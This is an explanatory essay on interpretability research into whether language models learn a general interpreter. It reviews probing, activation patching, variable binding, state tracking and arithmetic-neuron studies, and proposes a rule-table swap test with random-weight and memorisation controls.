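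Tests with altered programming languages can help show whether a model follows the rules in its prompt or falls back on familiar ones. If it runs programs correctly both with invented symbols and with familiar symbols whose meanings have been swapped, it is using the rules in its prompt, at least for operations like those in the test. If it succeeds with invented symbols but fails with swapped ones, it can apply the supplied rules, but the symbols' usual meanings interfere. If it fails with both, it may have no general way to apply rules, or it may be unable to read the formal notation. Researchers could check the second explanation by testing the model on single steps and by stating the same rules in plain English.

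A model could pass all these tests without having a single reusable mechanism. It could have separate mechanisms for tag systems, arithmetic and assignments, and still give the same answers on the tests as a model with one interpreter for all three.

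## What has been found inside models and what would show a learned interpreter

Since behavioural tests can't distinguish a single interpreter from a set of separate mechanisms, researchers also have to examine what happens inside the model. They have found several parts an interpreter would need, mostly in small models or on very simple tasks.

### Reading activations and changing them

*PatchLens* (2026), which explains interpretability methods to non-experts, calls a token's activation vectors, one from each layer, its "residual stream" and describes them as the model's running state for that token. Attention lets each position read only from its own residual stream and those of earlier positions.

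A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's activations. To look for the value of a variable x, they would run the model on thousands of short programs, save the activation vector h from one layer each time, and label it with the value that x had. A linear probe gives each possible value v the score

w_v · h + b_v

and picks the value with the highest score. Training adjusts the probe's numbers w and b and leaves the model unchanged. If the probe also works on new programs, the activations contain information about x.

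That doesn't show that the model uses the information. In the program "x = 7, y = 2, print y", a probe may well read the 7 from the activations at the end, even though x doesn't affect the answer. A network with random weights also usually preserves much of its input, so a probe can often recover x from a network that has learned nothing. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) cites findings that high probe scores often come from superficial cues in the text, and that probes can detect features a model doesn't use for its task.

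Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information. In the earlier example of adding 5 to 7, researchers would run the model once with the 5 and once with a 6 in its place, copy some of the activations from the second run into the first, and check whether the answer changes from 12 to 13. To measure a partial change, they can compare how strongly the model favours 13 over 12:

L = log p(13) − log p(12),

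effect = (L after patching − L in the first run) / (L in the second run − L in the first run).

If L is −4 in the first run, +4 in the second and +2 after patching, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75. An effect of 0 means the copied activations made no difference to L, and an effect of 1 means they moved it all the way to its value in the second run.

Ablation is a cruder causal intervention that removes a component or replaces its activation with an average. In *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Singh (2026) studied transformers trained on strings whose structure depends on a count. Their accuracy collapsed almost completely when Singh intervened on their representation of a stack, so the models depended on whatever the intervention disturbed. But damaging a computer's power supply would also stop it from adding, so a collapse in accuracy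 is weaker evidence than a specific new answer that the researchers predicted in advance.

Patching can also mislead if it copies too much. Near the end of a forward pass, the activations at the last token already contain the answer, so copying them will change the answer from 12 to 13 whether or not the model has a separate representation of the number it adds.

### Binding names to values

An interpreter has to track which value belongs to which name. Suppose a prompt describes Alice as friendly and Bob as tall, then ends with a question about Bob. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that the model attaches the same abstract label, a binding ID, to "Alice" and "friendly", and a different one to "Bob" and "tall". To answer, the model finds Bob's label and looks up the attribute that shares it.

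Their account predicts that if researchers swap the activations for "friendly" and "tall", the model will still connect Alice with "friendly", because each activation carries its label with it. A model that relied only on word order would mix up the pairs. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) reports that Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families and could transplant them between tasks.

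*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights on ten binding tasks. Retrieval by position worked well for items near the beginning or end of the text but became unreliable in the middle, where two other mechanisms gave sharper signals. Binding in released models therefore seems to combine several mechanisms.

Wu and colleagues studied how binding develops during training. They trained a transformer with 37.8 million weights on 17-line programs. Each of the first 16 lines sets a variable to a digit or to another variable, and the last line is a query for a variable's value. A shorter example is `k=2`, `j=k`, `b=j`, `w=j`, then a query for the value of w. The model has to go from w to j to k to 2 and ignore b. The chains in the experiment were up to four assignments long.

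At first the model only learned to answer with a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. It then reached 56% by favouring digits on the first two lines, where the answer often was. Much later, its accuracy rose above 99.9% on new programs.

To see how the final model worked, the researchers changed the digit at the start of a chain and copied activations from the altered run into the original one. In programs where the early shortcut didn't work, the digit's influence moved along the right-hand sides of the relevant assignments in layers 6 to 9. One attention head was used in both the second and third steps of a chain, which suggests the model reused some machinery.

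The researchers then found 10 directions in the residual stream that held digits and 26 that held variable names, and swapped only those parts between runs. The output changed as predicted in 92.17% of the digit swaps and 87.08% of the name swaps. This is strong evidence that the model represents names and values as separate, changeable quantities, much as a computer's memory does.

The trained model also kept the old shortcut. When the answer was on line 1, it often sent the digit straight to the end of the program, and it used the general method when the shortcut would have failed. A researcher would therefore need to test both programs where the shortcut works and programs where it fails to find both methods.

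This model has a memory for variables but almost no instruction set. Every line copies a value, so the model never has to add two variables or read a rule that defines a new operation.

### Keeping track of state

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models to report the order of three or five objects after a series of reshuffles. Most of their experiments started from Pythia-160M, a 160-million-weight model already trained on ordinary text. They also tested larger Pythia models, GPT-2 and models with random starting weights.

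An obvious way to do the task is to apply one reshuffle per layer and hold the current order in the activations. The researchers found no evidence of this. Many of the models instead combined neighbouring reshuffles in the manner of

a₀a₁a₂a₃ = (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃).

One layer computes the joint effect of each pair of reshuffles, the next combines pairs into fours, and the next combines fours into eights. Seven such layers can cover 128 reshuffles, which is enough for the sequences of 100 in the experiment.

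Other models first worked out whether the final order was an even or odd number of swaps away from the starting order. With three objects, this cuts the possible answers from six to three. The models then used a method like the first to choose among the remaining answers.

To distinguish these methods, the researchers changed the first reshuffle in a sequence and restored the original activations from the start of the text up to some token, one layer at a time. In models that combined neighbours, the stretch they had to restore to recover the original prediction roughly doubled with each layer. In models that used the even-or-odd shortcut, they expected that restoring a shorter stretch would recover about half the original prediction, on average, and that restoring the full stretch would recover all of it. The trained models fitted one pattern or the other, and probes gave matching results.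 Li and colleagues caution that these patterns are necessary but not sufficient evidence for the methods.

Two runs that differed only in the order of the training data could also end up with different methods. GPT-2 models divided about evenly between the two methods. Models that combined neighbours generally did better on longer sequences.

A search for an interpreter could reach the wrong conclusion if it looked only for a record of the current state after every step. A model that combines neighbouring steps stores how each group of steps would change any starting order. Its middle layers may have no record of the order after, say, step 37, even though its final answer is right.

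When a model writes out its steps, each forward pass has to make only one update. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, trained models similar to GPT-2 to write out their steps. One task had 60 possible states and 60 possible actions, so the model had to learn the outcomes of 3,600 combinations. Activation patching showed that the feedforward layers, especially the first and the last few, computed most of each update, and that attention heads had little effect on it.

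The last feedforward layer accounted for 72% of the rise in the score for the correct next state. The researchers could match 90.0% of its neurons to particular states. A neuron for state q was active mainly when the action and previous state led to q. Even very different prompts activated nearly the same neurons if they led to the same state, while prompts that led to different states activated different neurons. The researchers matched neurons to states by observation, while the patching shows which layers matter.

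Zhang and colleagues also put a wrong state into the text just before the model's next update. Accuracy fell to 1.7%. They treated this as a failure of robustness, but it is what we should want from an interpreter. In this task, the same action applied to two different states always gives two different results, so a model that correctly updates the wrong state must give an answer that doesn't match the original sequence. The researchers later trained a model on such errors and raised its accuracy to 89.6%. That model recovers from mistakes better, but it no longer simply applies the rules to the state it receives.

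After training on sequences of up to 20 actions, the model with the learned automaton got 99% of sequences right at length 20, 52.7% at length 23 and none at length 30. The automaton's rules are also fixed in the model's weights. Like the lookup table that can replace a language model in a universal loop, it runs one machine and cannot be given another to run.

### Applying a rule inferred from the prompt

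An interpreter must apply rules that it finds in its input. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a simple version of this ability in Llama3-70B, a released model with 70 billion weights. Each prompt contained two examples of a pattern, followed by an incomplete third one:

lamp river lamp
stone cup stone
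fig nail

The right continuation is "fig", because the third word repeats the first, whereas in the other pattern it repeats the second. The experiment used random tokens, so the model couldn't rely on familiar associations between words. The model got 95% of the prompts right.

Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that each do a different part of the task. Early-layer heads mark whether the last word of each example has the role of first word or second word. Middle-layer heads use these roles to predict which role comes next, and late-layer heads retrieve the word with that role from the unfinished example.

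Their patching experiment avoided the danger of copying a finished answer. The second prompt was

river lamp lamp
cup stone stone
nail fig

and the right continuation is again "fig", this time because the third word repeats the second. If the researchers copy only the role from this run into the first, the first run should follow the new pattern and answer "nail". Neither run gives that answer by itself, so a shift towards "nail" can't come from copying the second run's answer. The shift occurred, and it came from a fairly small set of heads.

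The researchers measured these effects on 20 prompts that the model had answered correctly. In a separate test, they switched off the most influential heads of each kind, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Switching off the least influential heads in the same layers had a comparable effect only after almost every head was off. The representations of roles kept some information about the particular words, so they weren't perfectly abstract.

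These heads apply one operation to arbitrary contents, as an interpreter must. But there were only two patterns, both very simple, and the model inferred them from examples rather than from a written rule.

### How training affects rule use

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small models on the same two patterns to find out when such mechanisms form. They averaged the activations at the last word of the example over many prompts with one pattern, did the same for the other pattern, and called the averages e_A and e_B. To switch a prompt from the first pattern to the second, they changed the activation z at that word to

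z − e_A + e_B

in every layer. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the model then gave exactly the answer that the other pattern requires.

| Training condition | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 200 different examples | Near 0% |
| 100,000 or more different examples | 100% |
| Vocabulary of 50 | 0% |
| Vocabulary of 100, two patterns | 5% |
| Vocabulary of 100, ten patterns | 95% |
| Vocabulary of 500 or more | Close to 100% |
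| No words tied to one role | 98% |
| Every word tied to one role | Near 0% |

In the last condition, each word appeared in only one role during training, so the model could get the right answers by memorising each word's role. It scored almost perfectly on new prompts that kept those roles, but the intervention hardly ever changed its answer as predicted. When the researchers reversed the words' roles, a model trained this way with a vocabulary of 100 failed, but models with larger vocabularies did not.

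With small vocabularies, the flip rate rose sharply when training continued long after the model had become accurate. A model can therefore learn a narrow solution first and a more abstract one later, with little change in its test score.

Li and Webb also trained a plain network without attention, and it reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs. They think varied data matter more than the architecture. This supports the optimists' expectation that varied training favours reusable machinery, at least for small tasks. But the trained models developed only the first of the three groups of heads found in Llama3-70B, and they applied the pattern by a different method. Li and Webb also never tested the models on a pattern absent from their training.

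### A shared workspace

The parts of an interpreter also have to exchange information. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) argues that Anthropic's Claude has a limited set of representations that many processes can use. The idea of a global workspace comes from a neuroscience theory of how some information in the brain becomes available for report and deliberate reasoning while most processing stays automatic.

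*Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), a blog summary of the research, describes a method for estimating which concepts a model is ready to put into words. The method averages, over many contexts, each activation's causal effect on the model's later output. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, that the workspace lies in a band of intermediate layers.

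An interpreter could use such a workspace to hold an instruction and its operands where several mechanisms can reach them. But the workspace alone isn't an interpreter, because something else has to read the instruction and carry it out. To connect the two findings, researchers would have to show that changing an operand in the workspace changes the result of whatever operation the prompt specifies.

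### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

The best-known evidence that models use narrow rules comes from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues concluded that language models add and multiply with a "bag of heuristics". Many neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the operands or the result, such as a range of values or a remainder.

For 47 + 38, one neuron might raise the score of every answer between 80 and 90, and another might raise the score of every answer ending in 5. Both would raise the score of 85, though neither computes the sum. The researchers examined one neuron that promotes tokens such as "5", "05" and "005", and classified it as a detector for results from 4 to 6.

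This finding weakens the claim that a model contains a clean algorithm for addition. A collection of such patterns may leave gaps, and it may not extend to numbers outside the ranges its neurons cover. The finding also fits the doubters' prediction that training accumulates rules that each work well enough on part of the data.

Later work showed that the heuristics aren't specific to one notation. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. They ranked neurons by their effect on the answer in each format, and many of the most important neurons were the same in all three. Removing these shared neurons sharply damaged the models' arithmetic, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

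The researchers then looked for calculations that Llama-3-8B got right in one format and wrong in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying activations for about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of failed additions and subtractions. It corrected 80% to 85% of failed multiplications, and results for division varied more. Copying activations for random neurons corrected almost nothing.

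Naganna and colleagues conclude that most failures happen because a shared mechanism is activated wrongly, not because each format has its own mechanism. The evidence for a shared mechanism is good, but the transfer result has a weakness. Its figures come from copying activations from successful runs with the same operands, and therefore the same answer. (The researchers also copied activations from runs with different operands, for comparison.) The copied activations came from layers 16 and above, and a probe could already read the answer from layer 19, so the patch may have carried over all or part of a finished answer. That would correct the output even if the failed run could not do the calculation.

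A bag of heuristics could still serve as one part of an interpreter. The interpreter needs that part to return 85 when given 47, 38 and an instruction to add, but the method could be messy. Naganna and colleagues cite a finding by Cheng and colleagues that models solving word problems first form an abstract representation of the operation and then compute the result. If the same arithmetic neurons also worked when a prompt defined an invented symbol to mean addition, that would suggest the model has a reusable component. If they worked only with familiar wording, the doubters' description would fit better.

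### Swapping the parts of an interpreter

A decisive test would combine these methods while a model follows rules it has never seen. Researchers could generate random rule tables the same size as U15,2's, the universal machine with 15 states and 2 symbols. Each table has 30 entries, and each entry specifies a symbol, a direction and a state, which allows 2 × 2 × 15 = 60 possibilities. There are therefore about 2 × 10^53 possible tables, too many for the model to have memorised.

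Every table would appear in two notations, which could be a compact line such as `A,0 -> 0,R,B` and an English sentence such as "In state A, if you read 0, write 0, move right and go to state B". The prompt would also give the current state and the symbol under the head, and the model would have to give the outcome of one step. Researchers should first check that the model does this reliably, because the components of a computation that usually fails would be hard to interpret.

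They would then use some of the tables to search for three components, one holding the current state, one the symbol just read, and one the branch, meaning the row of the table the model has selected. They should then fix these components and test them only on new tables. If they could choose new components for each table, or translate the activations in an arbitrarily complicated way, they could make almost any network appear to pass.

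For example, when U15,2 reads a 0 in state A, it writes 0, moves right and goes to B. If researchers leave the prompt unchanged but replace the model's internal representation of the symbol being read with a 1, the output should become "write 1, move right, stay in A". If they instead keep the 0 and replace the internal state with B, the output should be "write 1, move right, go to C". If they copy in the branch from a run that selected the row for state C reading 1, the output should be "write 0, move left, go to E".

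State F is a useful check because the machine does the same thing there whether it reads a 0 or a 1, so changing the internal symbol should not change the output. If the output does change, the patch has probably altered something besides the symbol.

To avoid copying a finished answer, the activations should come from a run with a different table. Let f be the table in the prompt and g the table in the run that supplies the activations. If researchers copy only a read symbol σ′ into a run whose state is q, the output should be

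f(q, σ′).

If the patch has instead carried over the other run's answer, the output will follow g. Suppose that table f is U15,2, and that g says to write 0, move left and go to G when state A reads a 1. After the patch, "write 1, move right, stay in A" would mean that the model has combined the new symbol with its own table, while "write 0, move left, go to G" would mean that it has only repeated the other run's answer. Yang and colleagues' experiment was convincing for the same reason.

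The same components should work when the two runs use different notations. If they work across tables but only within one notation, the model may have a separate interpreter for each notation, or it may represent the symbols differently and still share the later steps. Patching the branch as well as the symbol could help tell these possibilities apart.

The test could fail even if the model has learned an interpreter. Attention may let the model read the symbol from the prompt again in a later layer and undo the patch, so researchers might have to change the symbol in several places. A model that writes out its reasoning may also record the old symbol in text before it answers. Researchers could run their search on a compiled interpreter, whose components they already know, to check that the search can succeed.

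### Controls for false success

A network with random weights is an important control because interpretability methods can find apparent structure where there is none. Sparse autoencoders, for example, break activations into a few features from a large dictionary, and automated tools then describe what each feature responds to. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that common scores for these descriptions fail to separate a trained model from an untrained one, so a readable feature is not enough to show that a model learned anything.

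Researchers should run the same probes and the same search for components on an untrained copy of the model. If the probes read the state equally well there, their success can't be attributed to training. A harder control is an untrained network with a fitted codebook, like those that passed the universality test. Replacing one symbol's vector with another's would give the right new output on the table that the codebook encodes, but the network would fail on new tables because it never receives the rules as input.

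A model trained to memorise U15,2 would also pass the simplest version of the test. Its weights contain the outcomes for state A reading 0 and for state A reading 1, so changing the internal symbol could produce "write 1, move right, stay in A". But if researchers changed that row in the prompt, the model would still give the old outcome. Researchers therefore need the swaps across many new tables to distinguish an interpreter from a memorised machine.

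### Which parts of the test exist

Researchers have done something close to each part of this test, but in separate experiments.

| Part of the test | Closest result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping names and values | Wu and colleagues changed both in a small trained model | Operations other than copying |
| Finding the current state | Zhang and colleagues matched neurons to states | Rules supplied in the prompt |
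| Changing the rule the model applies | Yang and colleagues did this in Llama3-70B | Written rules, and more than two patterns |
| Using the same components across notations | Naganna and colleagues found shared neurons in three formats | Unfamiliar operations |
| Untrained control | Heap and colleagues compared trained and random transformers | Swaps of state, symbol and branch |
| Memorising control | Li and Webb trained models on words with fixed roles | Memorised rule tables |

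*Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) studies Turing machines themselves rather than language models, so it is further from the full test than its title suggests. It examines what happens when a universal machine sometimes misreads the description of the machine it is simulating. No published experiment appears to swap the state, the read symbol and the branch inside a pretrained language model while it follows an unseen rule table, whether in one notation or two.
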